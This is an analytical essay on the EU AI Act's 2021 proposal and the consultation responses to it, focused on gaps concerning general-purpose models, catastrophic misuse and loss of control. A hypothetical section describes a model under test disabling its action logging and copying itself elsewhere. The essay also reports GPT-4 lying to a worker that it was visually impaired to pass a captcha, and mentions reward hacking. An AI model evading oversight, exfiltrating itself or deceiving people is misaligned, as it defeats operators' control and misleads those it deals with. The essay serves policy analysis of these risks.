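The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. It also estimated that employers would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time people spent on oversight. The Commission had an interest in showing that its rules were affordable.

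One obvious weakness was that, except for remote biometric identification, the provider of a stand-alone system would assess its own work without an independent body. A company that had overlooked bias in its data could easily overlook it again during the assessment. The Commission defended this by arguing that the industry was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. This was a fair point in 2021, and under Article 43 the Commission could later require outside checks.

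Now suppose the same company also sells a spam filter. The two programs may be technically very similar, since both read a text and sort it into a category. But the company would have no duties under the proposal for the spam filter, because it is not part of a regulated product, performs none of the listed uses, and neither talks to people nor produces deep fakes. The company could still follow a voluntary code of conduct. A mistake by the spam filter means somebody misses an email, whereas a mistake by the CV program may keep somebody from getting a job. A rule based on the underlying technique would have treated the two programs alike. The best argument for the Commission's approach is that it put the costs of compliance where the harm was likely to be.

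The 2021 proposal also let responsibility pass to whoever changed a system's purpose. If an employer repurposed the CV program to decide whom to dismiss, Article 28 would treat the employer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original company would no longer count as the provider, which is fair if it never offered the program for that purpose.

### One system, one use, and the people it affects

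The White Paper and the 2021 proposal use quite different methods, but both assess one system in one use at a time. Article 9 of the proposal, for example, required a provider to analyse the known and foreseeable risks "associated with each high-risk AI system".

This can miss harm that builds up across many systems, even in recruitment. Imagine that most large employers in a city buy CV programs that share the same flaw and reject people with gaps in their employment history. Each program denies an applicant one interview, but together they may shut that applicant out of the local labour market. No single provider has caused this, and none is well placed to discover it. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission could consider how widely people used a system and whether those affected could opt out, but a provider assessing its own program had no comparable duty to look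 at what its competitors were selling.

Both documents are mostly about identifiable people who suffer an injury or a violation of their rights. The White Paper also mentions damage to property and significant effects on the rights of companies. Under the 2021 proposal, a use could be added to the high-risk list only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the European Commission also considered harms beyond those to individuals. It justified the rules on AI in the courts partly by AI's possible effects on democracy and the rule of law, and recital 28 allows environmental protection to be considered when assessing how severe a harm could be.

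The broadest description of harm is the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(44). It covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, as well as events that might have led to such harm but did not. The Commission used this definition to decide what providers of high-risk systems had to report to the authorities, so it applied only to systems already on one of the lists.

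## What would the 2021 text have done with a general-purpose model or a catastrophe?

Suppose an American company sells access to a language model like GPT-3 over the internet. Its documentation explains how to send text to the model and what each reply costs, but not what customers should use the model for. A small firm in Lyon buys access and builds a recruitment tool, which sends each CV to the model with an instruction to score the candidate from 1 to 10, then shows the employer a ranked list. The tool does the same job as an ordinary CV program, but two companies share the work, and the 2021 proposal would have given nearly all the duties to the Lyon firm.

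### The model and the tool built on it

The model itself almost certainly counts as an AI system, which the European Commission defined as software that uses certain listed techniques and can generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. Deep learning was on the list, text is content, and the customer sets the objective by writing an instruction. The company's location doesn't matter because the proposal covered anyone who put an AI system on the EU market. The company could reasonably argue that it sells a component and not a system if it only published the model's parameters as a file, but it runs a working service that takes in text and returns text.

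The model's intended purpose is harder to identify. Since the company hasn't stated a use, the model has either no intended purpose or one as broad as "processing text", and neither matches anything in Annex III. Promotional material also helps determine the intended purpose, so the result could change if the company's website featured a customer's CV-screening tool as a success story. The company could avoid that risk by removing the story.

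The model isn't a safety component of a lift or a medical device either, so it would not have been high-risk. The duty to label deep fakes covered images, audio and video but not text. The model company could have sold access throughout the EU without testing, documenting or registering the model.

The recruitment tool is high-risk whatever model it contains, and the firm in Lyon is its provider. Under Article 28, a company took on a provider's duties if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modified one. The firm meets the first condition but not the second, because the model wasn't high-risk to begin with. In recital 53 the European Commission made the provider responsible "regardless of whether" it had designed or developed the system.

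The answer is less clear if an employer skips the Lyon firm and pastes CVs straight into the model. The employer has arguably put a new high-risk system into service for its own use and become its provider. It could also have merely used a system that isn't high-risk, in which case nobody has any duties, even though the same model is ranking the same candidates. The Commission did not settle this, although pasting text straight into the model was the normal way to use GPT-3.

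### Who has the information

The firm in Lyon now has to show that its tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It can do some of this alone, but it depends on the model company for the rest.

| Duty of the Lyon firm | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training data for bias and gaps (Article 10) | The text the model learned from | The model company |
| Document the system's development (Article 11) | The model's training methods and data; the firm's own code and instructions | Mostly the model company |
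| Achieve suitable accuracy (Article 15) | Test results on realistic CVs | The Lyon firm |
| Guard against tampering with the training data (Article 15) | Control over the model's training | The model company |
| Let a person oversee and override the ranking (Article 14) | Control over the tool's design | The Lyon firm |

The data requirement in Article 10 is the hardest to meet. According to recital 44, training data should be sufficiently representative, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The firm can't vouch for this when the data are hundreds of billions of words that it has never seen and that nobody chose with recruitment in mind. It could send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's sex and compare the scores. That would be good evidence of whether the model discriminates, and probably more use to applicants than an inspection of the training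 data, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 10.

Updates to the model are another problem. In recital 66 the European Commission required a new assessment whenever a change might affect a system's compliance. It made an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider had planned the changes and assessed them in advance. If the model company replaces its model with a new version, the tool may start to rank candidates differently. The firm may then need a new assessment because of a change it didn't make or plan and may not know about.

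Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, traced such problems to the Commission's expectation that a company would choose a purpose and then build a system for it. They compared this with the rules for geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil. Fabrics for roads and dams have to meet different European standards, and a manufacturer can adapt its product to each. The maker of a general-purpose model, however, builds it before customers choose its purposes. Boine and Rolnick argued that even a company that wanted to comply in advance could not, because different uses need different data and tests, and there are too many uses to prepare for.

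Boine and Rolnick thought customers would do no better. They expected some to ignore the law and others to keep these models out of high-risk uses. The rest would have to obtain the training data, write the documentation and, in most cases, train the model further. They considered this unrealistic for schools, courts and emergency services, which they expected to be the main users of high-risk systems.

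Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, presented this analysis as a conference draft in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the problem much easier to see. Their conclusion that neither side could comply is too strong. The Lyon firm could measure accuracy and provide human oversight without help, and the model company could document its data and publish general test results without knowing every use, which is roughly what later versions of the Act required. But they were right about the duties that depend on training data, which the firm must meet using information the model company holds.

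### Recital 60 and Annex IV

The 2021 proposal mentioned models like this one in two places. One was recital 60, with its request that suppliers of pre-trained models cooperate "as appropriate". If the firm in Lyon had asked for a description of the training data, the model company could have replied that this was inappropriate, for example because the data were a trade secret. The firm could not have enforced the recital, and no article required suppliers to cooperate.

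Annex IV, which was binding, set out what the technical documentation for a high-risk system had to contain, including any use of pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the provider had used, integrated or modified them. But this duty fell on the firm in Lyon, which could truthfully write that it used a certain company's model through an online interface, with certain instructions. An inspector would learn which model the tool used but very little about how the model worked. The Commission could amend Annex IV by delegated act, so it could later have demanded more detail from the firm, but it could not have used this power to make the model company provide that detail.

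The final Act closed part of this gap. It requires third-party suppliers and providers to agree on how to share the necessary information and assistance, with an exception for open-source tools, according to *Article 25*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the law.

### The case for regulating only the final use

There is a serious argument for placing no legal duties on the model company. A model that ranks job candidates may also write dialogue for computer games and descriptions of second-hand furniture. A candidate suffers harm only because the Lyon firm chose to enter recruitment, and the firm knows which people its tool will affect. EU product law often works similarly. Under recital 55, for example, the manufacturer of a finished product had to ensure that an AI safety component in it complied with the rules. This approach also gives the model company a commercial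 reason to share information, since customers with legal duties will prefer suppliers that help them comply.

The Council put this view into a draft amendment in November 2021. Boine and Rolnick quote a recital under which a general-purpose system should not be considered to have an intended purpose, so selling one should not "as such" trigger any requirements. The 2021 proposal had much the same effect, but the Commission had not said so openly.

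In the recruitment case this argument is mostly right. The harm occurs when an employer rejects somebody, the authorities know which firm sold the tool, and that firm can test it for discrimination. But the firm has no right to information about the underlying model, and a small customer has little bargaining power with the few companies that sell such models. A duty on model suppliers to provide documentation would fix most of this without a separate category for general-purpose models.

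Boine and Rolnick objected that a model can cause harm outside the settings the law treats as sensitive. ChatGPT falsely claimed that an American radio host had embezzled money, and a companion chatbot encouraged a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. Neither use was on the high-risk list. But someone who favors regulating final uses could accept both examples and ask for a longer list. Whether that would also be enough to address large-scale harm depends on how the harm comes about.

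### A model that helps make a biological weapon

Suppose the company's next model can guide a person with modest training through growing and spreading a dangerous virus. GPT-3 could not do this, but the Commission had described its basic regulatory choices as "future-proof", so it is fair to test them on a more capable model.

The proposal's rules on reasonably foreseeable misuse came close to covering criminal use of a powerful language model. Such use was certainly foreseeable in 2021, but the rules bound only providers of high-risk systems. They also fit general-purpose models badly, because misuse meant using a system outside its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no clear intended purpose.

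The firm in Lyon would have had to assess foreseeable misuse, but only of a recruitment tool. That duty could not sensibly be read to include checking whether an employer might use the tool to help grow a virus. Article 9 also limited how much the firm had to test. As Boine and Rolnick point out, testing did not need to "go beyond what is necessary" to achieve the intended purpose. The firm could therefore have followed every rule while testing only how well the model ranked candidates. Neither company would have had a duty to find out what information about viruses people could get from the model.

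The person making the weapon is also hard to regulate through this law. The Commission's definition of a user excluded people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, an exclusion that arguably covers someone working alone at home. Further rules on the final use would add little, because murder and terrorism are already crimes and someone willing to start an epidemic would ignore the instructions for use.

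The number of possible victims would not have changed this, because under Article 7(2) it mattered only for uses within the eight listed areas, and biology was not one of them.

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covered only exclusively military systems, so it would not have covered a commercial model with thousands of civilian customers. It would have covered a model that a defence laboratory built for itself to design weapons. In recital 12, the European Commission described a narrower exclusion, limited to military uses that fall exclusively under the EU's common foreign and security policy, but Article 2(3), the binding provision, did not repeat that limit.

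Boine and Rolnick gave a real example of a related danger. Researchers took an open-source drug-discovery model and reversed the setting that made it avoid toxic molecules. It suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons, within six hours according to a news report that Boine and Rolnick cite. Better training data would not have prevented this, because the model needed information about toxicity to avoid toxic molecules. The model was specialised and had a clear purpose, so the example shows that the gap in the 2021 text extended beyond general-purpose models.

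Their other example, ChaosGPT, is weaker. Somebody set up the program to destroy humanity, and it collected research on weapons of mass destruction. This is better evidence that people will try such things than that a model could help them succeed.

In the weapon case, the proposal's most useful provision was a power to act after release. Articles 65 and 67 would have let national authorities examine an AI system that appeared to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They could have ordered its provider to remove the risk or withdraw the system, even if the system complied with every rule in the Act. Authorities could have used this power directly against the model company. The European Commission wrote in its memorandum that authorities should be able to step in when AI systems "generate unexpected risks, which warrant rapid action".

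Before an authority could act under the 2021 text, it would have had to discover the danger, and the company that made the model had no duty to look for it or report it. A company that sold access over the internet could have shut the model down when ordered to, but if it had published the parameters for download, a recall would not have reached the copies already on other people's computers.

### One failure in hundreds of products

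Now suppose the model company releases an update that makes the model occasionally leave out the word "not" when it summarises a long document. By the next morning the fault is in hundreds of products that other companies have built on the model, including the recruitment tool, a program that summarises medicine leaflets for pharmacies, an online tax adviser and an assistant that helps engineers at an electricity company read maintenance reports.

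The proposal would have dealt with these products separately. The recruitment tool would have been high-risk, so the firm in Lyon would have had to monitor it and either correct the fault or withdraw the tool. The pharmacy program would probably have been high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needed an outside check. The only requirement for the tax adviser would have been to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.

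The entry on critical infrastructure covered only safety components. The assistant at the electricity company would therefore be high-risk if it automatically shut down dangerous equipment. It probably would not be if it only summarised reports, even though a summary that mistakenly read "safe to switch on" instead of "not safe to switch on" could lead an engineer to cause the same blackout.

Regulating the final use partly protects against harm of this kind. It protects people who apply for jobs through the Lyon firm's tool, and a longer list of regulated uses could bring in the pharmacies. But several hundred companies would each be looking for a fault that one company could fix for all of them. This differs from many employers buying CV programs that happen to share a flaw, because here a single company caused the problem and is well placed to correct it. The law would not have required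 it to do so unless an authority used its power over dangerous systems.

The rules on serious incidents would not have filled this gap. Only providers of high-risk systems would have had to report incidents, to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. A French authority might have heard about the recruitment tool and a Polish one about a different product, while the company whose model both products used would not have had to report anything. The proposal would have created a European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national authorities could exchange information. They might have worked out the common cause there, especially if the Annex IV documentation named the same model for each product. But they would have received reports only about high-risk products.

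Counting the people affected would have raised a similar problem. Article 7(2) required the Commission to consider how widely people used "an AI system", which in practice meant a system with a particular intended purpose. Each of the several hundred products might have only a few thousand users. The total across all the products would indicate how much depends on the model, but the Commission would have had no reason to calculate it when deciding whether tax advice belonged on the list.

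Boine and Rolnick criticised the proposal for treating AI as harmful only to individuals. They listed collective harms that general-purpose models could cause, such as political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies whose models everyone uses. Saying that the proposal considered only individuals is a slight overstatement, since the Commission justified the infrastructure entry partly by the disruption of ordinary social and economic life. But they were right that the proposal had no way to deal with harm caused by many products depending on the same model.

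### A system that evades its operators during testing

In the last case, the company is testing a new model before release. The model can use a computer to write and run programs. During one test it disables the software that records its actions, copies itself to another machine and continues working there. The testers notice the next day.

Article 14 of the proposal required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It applied only to these systems, and only while they were in use, so it did not cover a model under test. A stop button also works only if somebody knows when to press it and the system hasn't found a way around it. The built-in constraints in recital 48 addressed the risk of a system getting around the button, but also only for high-risk systems.

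If a company's model had escaped from a test before going on sale, the company would not have had to report it. A near miss could count as a serious incident, but the reporting duty applied only to high-risk systems already on the EU market. The company could have fixed the immediate problem and started selling access a month later without telling any authority. The entry on critical infrastructure also would not have covered an escaped copy that disrupted a power grid from outside.

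The case is extreme, but testing had already revealed milder behaviour of this kind by the time Boine and Rolnick wrote. They describe an evaluation in which GPT-4 tried to get past a captcha, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked for help from a worker hired through an online platform, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test. This was not a loss of control, because GPT-4 was pursuing a task its testers had given it and deceived an outsider rather than them. But a regulator would want to know about such behaviour before the model went on sale, and the 2021 proposal required nobody to report it.

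A system that can act through a computer network can cause harm before anyone has bought it. Regulating the final use can't prevent that harm, because there is no final use yet. Waiting until a product reaches the market to protect the public is reasonable for a recruitment tool, which can't reject anybody while it is still in the laboratory.

The proposal came closest to covering this case in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new AI for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. If testing revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 53 required the company to reduce the risk immediately or suspend development and testing until it had done so. That rule would have made sense for a model that had disabled its own monitoring. But joining a sandbox was voluntary, and the Commission had designed sandboxes mainly to encourage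 innovation.

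## Who pointed out the gap before 2022, and what did they ask for?

Several groups of researchers wrote to the Commission or its advisers about parts of this problem, some before the 2021 proposal. Their three main opportunities were the consultations on the HLEG's draft guidelines (ended 1 February 2019), the White Paper (ended June 2020) and the 2021 proposal (ended August 2021).

People who discuss these responses today often merge three claims. The first is that a law that sorts AI by sector or use fails to cover general-purpose systems. The second is that such a law gives too little weight to harms that are unlikely but enormous. The third, about loss of control, is that the law needs rules to keep people able to direct and stop AI systems. Each claim is independent of the others. For example, the software that controls a reactor has one use and fits a category, yet its failure could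 be a catastrophe. A general-purpose model that writes marketing copy may never hurt anyone, even though it fits none of the categories.

### Malicious use, and nothing on AGI

In January 2019 Avin and Belfield responded to the HLEG's draft on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. They did not mention the disputed passage on AGI, though they were well placed to defend it. They described CSER as a group that studies "the security implications of emerging technologies". Most of their proposals came from a 2018 report they had written with 26 international experts on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI.

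They recommended red teaming, in which security experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers could also assess the dangers of some research before publishing it, and try to forecast which advances would help attackers. Their boldest idea was to monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, skilled people, code and data, much as governments monitor nuclear material and chemical plants. They wrote only that this might be feasible and appropriate "under certain circumstances".

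They also suggested that a central provider could let customers use an AI system without showing them its technical details. The provider could then limit how fast customers used it and forbid harmful uses. OpenAI later sold access to GPT-3 in roughly this way.

These measures suit a general-purpose model because its developer can take them before anyone has chosen a use. But Avin and Belfield offered them as additions to a list of voluntary methods and did not ask for a law. They also advised the HLEG to call AI a "dual-use" technology, with good and bad applications, and to avoid stories of a "robot apocalypse". Given that advice, they were unlikely to argue for a footnote about self-improving machines, though they may simply have thought misuse more urgent.

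### Rare disasters and the White Paper's test

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) states the claim about rare disasters most clearly. The Centre was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, so this was also the Institute's response.

The White Paper's two-part test depended on whether significant risks "can be expected to occur" in a sector and are "likely to arise" from a use. The Centre objected that catastrophes are usually unlikely. An accident at a nuclear power plant that uses AI is unlikely, for example, but a single one would cause large-scale harm. The Centre asked the Commission to define risk as a combination of probability and severity, as the Commission had done in its own general risk assessment method in 2015.

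The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one machine kills one worker every year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. On average, each machine kills one person a year. Read literally, the White Paper's test would cover only the first machine.

Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group with members in Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, read the test differently. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, they wrote that it already took account of severity and likelihood, and they listed operating nuclear plants among the uses that would be high-risk in the energy sector. They were probably right about the plants, which seem to fit the White Paper's examples of risky sectors and uses. But they described high-risk areas as those where severe harm is "so probable"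 that only outside checks can protect people, which was the reading that worried the Centre.

The Commission's 2021 proposal came close to what the Centre wanted, because it assessed risk by the severity of a harm as well as its probability. The Commission may have done this for other reasons, since product regulators commonly define risk that way. The bigger obstacle in 2021 was the limit to eight areas. The White Paper did not include that limit, so nobody could have objected to it in 2020.

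Both groups also worried about AI systems that are safe alone but dangerous together. They cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and US shares suddenly lost about a trillion dollars. The market recovered quickly, partly because regulators had required automatic breaks in trading. The Centre feared that a similar failure in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible, and asked that developers test such systems in conditions as interconnected as those they would operate in.

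Much of what these groups wrote about large-scale harm concerned harm milder than a catastrophe. The Centre's example was social media, where recommendation algorithms might damage public debate without clearly violating any one person's rights. It advised the Commission to be cautious, because claims that YouTube's algorithm radicalised viewers had not held up so far. It suggested counting users, so that a system used by millions of Europeans every day would face more scrutiny than one used by hundreds once a week. In 2021, the Commission included how widely a system is used among its criteria for extending the high-risk list. This criterion helps with harm spread thinly over many people, but much less with a dangerous system that has only one user.

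### Systems that fit no single category

Within weeks of GPT-3's announcement, the Centre for the Governance of AI also argued that the White Paper's test suited narrow applications in one sector but did not fit some other systems. The Centre's main examples were cybersecurity tools, which many sectors use, and personal assistants, which can do many things. It warned that such systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny" while posing more risks than an application in a single sector.

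GPT-3 appeared only in a footnote, next to AlphaZero and Agent57, two game-playing programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The Centre cited all three as signs that AI was becoming more general, but admitted that such systems were not yet common. It asked the Commission to clarify how it would assess them, but did not suggest an answer.

Belfield and colleagues wanted suppliers of multi-purpose AI components to meet the same requirements as the companies that built products on them. They considered an alternative in which the law would make those companies solely responsible, and require only that the supplier's terms of sale not prevent them from complying. They called this "clearly insufficient", because the component might be the part that needed testing and inspection.

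This is the situation of the recruitment firm in Lyon, described ten months before the Commission published its proposal. In recital 60, the Commission chose something even weaker than the option they had rejected. Their own remedy was too strict, because a supplier can't meet requirements that depend on a use it doesn't know about, though it could have kept records of its data and methods.

The same researchers wanted developers to record how much computing power they used to build and test a system. An auditor could compare this with the computing power the company had available, and a large difference might reveal work the company had not reported. This would help in supervising a model developer, regardless of what its customers did with the model.

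The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, moved GPT-3 from a footnote into the main argument. It predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", as quoted in the reading notes *Brakel2021FLIPosition*. The Institute concluded that the law should stop classifying systems by a few stated purposes and should require a complete assessment of all their intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Another set of notes, *Literature note on Future of Life*, reports that the Institute gave an example of harm in which GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence in the sentences it wrote.

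The Institute had found the central weakness of the draft, its dependence on the provider's stated purpose for a system. But its solution was hard to apply. According to the first notes, the possible misuses of such a system might be endless, and according to the second, the Institute had not described the assessment in enough detail. A developer could avoid the first problem by testing for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful advice on growing a virus, instead of trying to list every customer and purpose. A regulator would still have to decide which abilities to test for and what result was acceptable.

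Five of the people behind the 2020 Cambridge and Valencia response also commented on the proposal. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, were "generally very supportive", particularly of the risk-based approach. They named GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told the rules. They also described a firm that adapts a general language model for legal or medical decisions, and wrote that it was unclear whether the firm or the model's maker had to meet the requirements.

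In most cases it was the firm, but their worry about loopholes was justified where an employer used a model directly. Even so, they no longer proposed, as they had in 2020, that suppliers meet the requirements. They only urged the Commission to consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before those systems became more dominant in the market.

Their request on Article 7 was far more precise. They wanted to delete point 1(a), which limited additions to the high-risk list to its eight existing areas, and to let the Commission add systems that posed a substantial risk of harm to society. Their example was personal assistants that offer financial, legal or medical advice. The deletion might have had a much larger effect than they claimed, because without point 1(a) the Commission could arguably have added general-purpose models to the list by delegated act, whatever their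 intended purpose. A company would probably have challenged this in court, because a delegated act may not change the essential elements of a law.

### What companies wanted

Companies noticed the problem too. Google argued in its response to the 2021 proposal that the creators of general-purpose systems would find it difficult or impossible to comply. DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft also suggested changes to account for AI that can perform many tasks. OpenAI urged the Commission not to ban general-purpose systems in future, even if some of their uses were high-risk.

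These requests don't amount to a complete exemption, but Google's argument supports something close to one. If the makers of models can't comply, the duties have to fall on their customers or on nobody. Google had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. But its argument was reasonable for the requirements that assume a known use, and the Council reached a similar conclusion in November 2021.

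Other industry groups were less definite or had different complaints. CIPL (2021), a data-policy think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, asked for "targeted adjustments" to clarify who is responsible for what when companies use general-purpose or open-source AI. Seven national AI associations objected in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the definition of AI was already too broad.

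### Loss of control

The claim about loss of control hardly appears in these responses. In 2020 Belfield and colleagues mentioned "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control" once, in a list of other possible risks, alongside energy grid failures and large-scale job losses. They did not propose a rule specifically for such systems.

Two of their general proposals would still have helped. One was to stop a system from operating when its inputs or outputs fall outside a range defined in advance as safe. The other was to keep records of incidents, including those found during development. They gave the example of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A developer whose model disabled its own monitoring during a test would have had to record it. But the group proposed both measures as requirements for high-risk applications,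 so a model with no specific use yet might not have been covered.

Clarke and colleagues came closest to proposing legal language on the subject in 2021. They wanted to add a sentence to Article 15 stating that measures to ensure "specification, assurance and alignment" may improve a system's robustness. Alignment means that a system pursues the goals its designers intend. The sentence would have introduced the term into the law without creating any obligation, and it too would have applied only to high-risk systems.

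The Centre for the Governance of AI applied the idea of alignment to a consumer problem. It asked companies to disclose conflicts of interest between an AI assistant and its user, such as when the assistant recommends the company's own products over better ones. Superintelligence appears in its response only in the title of an article it cites.

| Response | General-purpose systems escape the categories | Rare disasters count too little | Loss of control needs rules |
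|---|---|---|---|
| Avin and Belfield, 2019 | Not raised | Not raised; focus on malicious use | Not raised |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2020 | Yes; clarify the test | Yes; define risk by probability and severity | Not raised |
| Belfield and colleagues, 2020 | Yes; bind suppliers of components | No; thought the test covered severity | Named as a concern, with no separate rule |
| Future of Life Institute, August 2021 | Yes; assess all uses and foreseeable misuses | Asked for full and future risks to count | Not among its three main recommendations |
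| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | Yes; consider how to regulate high-risk uses | Raised harm to society instead | One optional sentence on alignment |

These respondents knew the arguments about loss of control, and CSER exists largely to study such threats. They may have kept quiet because the HLEG had just fought over AGI and called it speculative, or because they expected other institutions to deal with it. Clarke and colleagues wrote that regulation is "not always the most appropriate tool" for longer-term challenges to society, and recommended public funding to monitor progress in AI. None of the five responses to the Commission contained a request for a binding rule aimed at loss of control.

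### The objection from present harms

Civil and human rights organisations thought the Commission was missing something else. Valenti and Beltrà (2020), in *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, responded on behalf of the Open Society European Policy Institute, the Brussels policy branch of the Open Society Foundations. They opposed limiting binding rules to high-risk uses because this would "miss an opportunity to address existing harms". They wanted the law to cover all uses that pose risks to people, with separate rules for public authorities. They called for mandatory public registers of governments' automated decision systems and a ban on biometric identification in public places.

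The 2021 proposal did not satisfy these groups. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital-rights organisations, warned that AI can systematically target, harm and exclude marginalised communities, and doubted that the Act went far enough to address this. In Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, published that November, 114 civil society organisations said that AI worsens existing power imbalances, often at the expense of the most marginalised people.

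This is a serious argument about priorities. The biased facial-analysis programs in the White Paper already existed in 2020, whereas no language model could yet help anybody start an epidemic. Regulators with limited time and money have good reason to begin with harms they can document and victims who can complain. The argument is weaker as a reason to do nothing about irreversible harms, because it would be too late to regulate once those had been documented.

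The researchers worried about advanced AI were more cautious than Open Society about the scope of the law. Belfield and colleagues supported starting with high-risk uses, making sure the rules worked, and then considering whether to extend them. Open Society wanted broad coverage from the start. It also complained that the Commission's approach would miss "potential transfers to other sectors", and listed inappropriate repurposing among its concerns about AI. These points come close to the claim about categories, although Valenti and Beltrà were thinking of harm to people's rights.

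Their broader scope would have closed part of the gap. It could have covered a tax-advice or pharmacy program built on a general-purpose model, since both uses pose risks to people. It would probably not have covered a model that evades its operators during a test, before anyone uses it.

### How visible and how specific the warnings were

In its White Paper consultation, the Commission asked respondents to rate six concerns from 1 to 5: safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplained decisions, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. Anyone worried about general-purpose systems or catastrophes had to explain this in a separate text, so average ratings across the 1,215 responses would not have shown either worry.

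The most public warning was also the vaguest, and its requests were not specific enough to write into law. In the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), published on 14 June, European AI researchers compared AI with the internet, which early policy choices had shaped for decades. According to the institute's *FLI June 2020 Newsletter* (2020), they asked for a "meaningful, future-oriented approach" and warned that companies and lobby groups might play down the risks. The newsletter also reports that Politico covered the letter.

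The Commission received 304 responses to its proposal in 2021, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues. *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (Johnson, 2021) reported that much of the commentary was about which kinds of AI belonged in the high-risk category. General-purpose systems were one part of that debate, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also wrote about them, so officials are unlikely to have missed the subject.

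Some of the researchers also had direct contact with the Commission. Clarke and colleagues mentioned "many useful discussions" with it, including a presentation at a Commission event in 2020. The Commission therefore knew some of the people who sent it responses, but this doesn't show that they talked about general-purpose models in those discussions.

Uuk dates the warnings to August 2021, after the draft came out. The June 2020 responses are more awkward for the Commission because it could still have used them when writing the draft. Specific proposals on general-purpose systems mostly came later. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) begins with three pages on the subject.

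The main exception was the 2020 proposal to bind suppliers of multi-purpose components, which specified who should have duties and why. But it was one of 28 recommendations, and it came near the end of the summary, under "General", after a point about companies that pass off human labour as AI. Belfield and colleagues said their key recommendation was that the Commission keep its proposed framework and "not water it down".

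## Why was the framework built around uses and individual harm?

The Commission left general-purpose systems out of its proposal even though it had received specific advice on them ten months before publication. Its reasons are hard to establish, but several factors may have contributed. The AI in use at the time was mostly narrow, EU law favours certain kinds of rules, and the Commission wanted people to trust AI and use it. The Commission also asked the public about a limited set of concerns, and heard from sceptical experts and from companies that opposed wider duties.

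Much of the first-hand evidence on the draft comes from Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the work on it. He published his recollections in 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had changed the debate and he had become critical of parts of the law, so hindsight may have affected them. Smuha wrote in 2019, only months after the events she described, but about the HLEG rather than the draft law.

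### Most AI in use was narrow

If the technology of the time explains the framework's focus on uses and individual harm, the early documents should describe AI that does one job, and the later ones should start to describe it differently once models like GPT-3 appear.

*A definition of AI* (2018), a short paper by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence meant to give members and readers a shared understanding of the subject, used a floor-cleaning system as its main example. A camera photographs the floor, a program trained on labelled pictures decides whether it is dirty, and a vacuum cleaner starts if it is. The group divided AI into narrow and general, and wrote that the systems then in use were narrow. It listed common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and the ability of a machine to define its own purpose among the unsolved problems on the way to general AI.

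This was accurate in December 2018, but it did not account for GPT-3, which was useful in several hundred products without having self-awareness or a purpose of its own. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also explained how systems learn from labelled examples and from rewards, but it mentioned unsupervised learning without explaining it. That method works without labels, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2 two months later. The final version of the paper, *A definition of AI* (2019), kept the group's warning that the description was a "very crude oversimplification" of the field.

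The White Paper came out three months before GPT-3, and its examples are of the same narrow kind. Timing explains the 2021 proposal much less well, because the Commission published it almost a year after GPT-3 and still gave the provider's stated use even more weight than the White Paper had. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) wrote that the Commission still had mostly narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images or text, and expected the provider of a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers. That is reasonable for a small image classifier, whose maker can describe the pictures it was trained on. *A law for foundation models*, a critical article on the OECD's AI website, argues that the approach assumed that a system "respects boundaries" and was too static for the AI of 2023.

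In April 2021, the European Commission called AI an "emerging general-purpose technology" in the summary of its *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Economists use that term for inventions such as electricity that change many industries. The Commission was referring to AI as a whole, which it described in the same sentence as a family of programming techniques, rather than to general-purpose models. It then named two kinds of risk, those to safety and security and those to fundamental rights.

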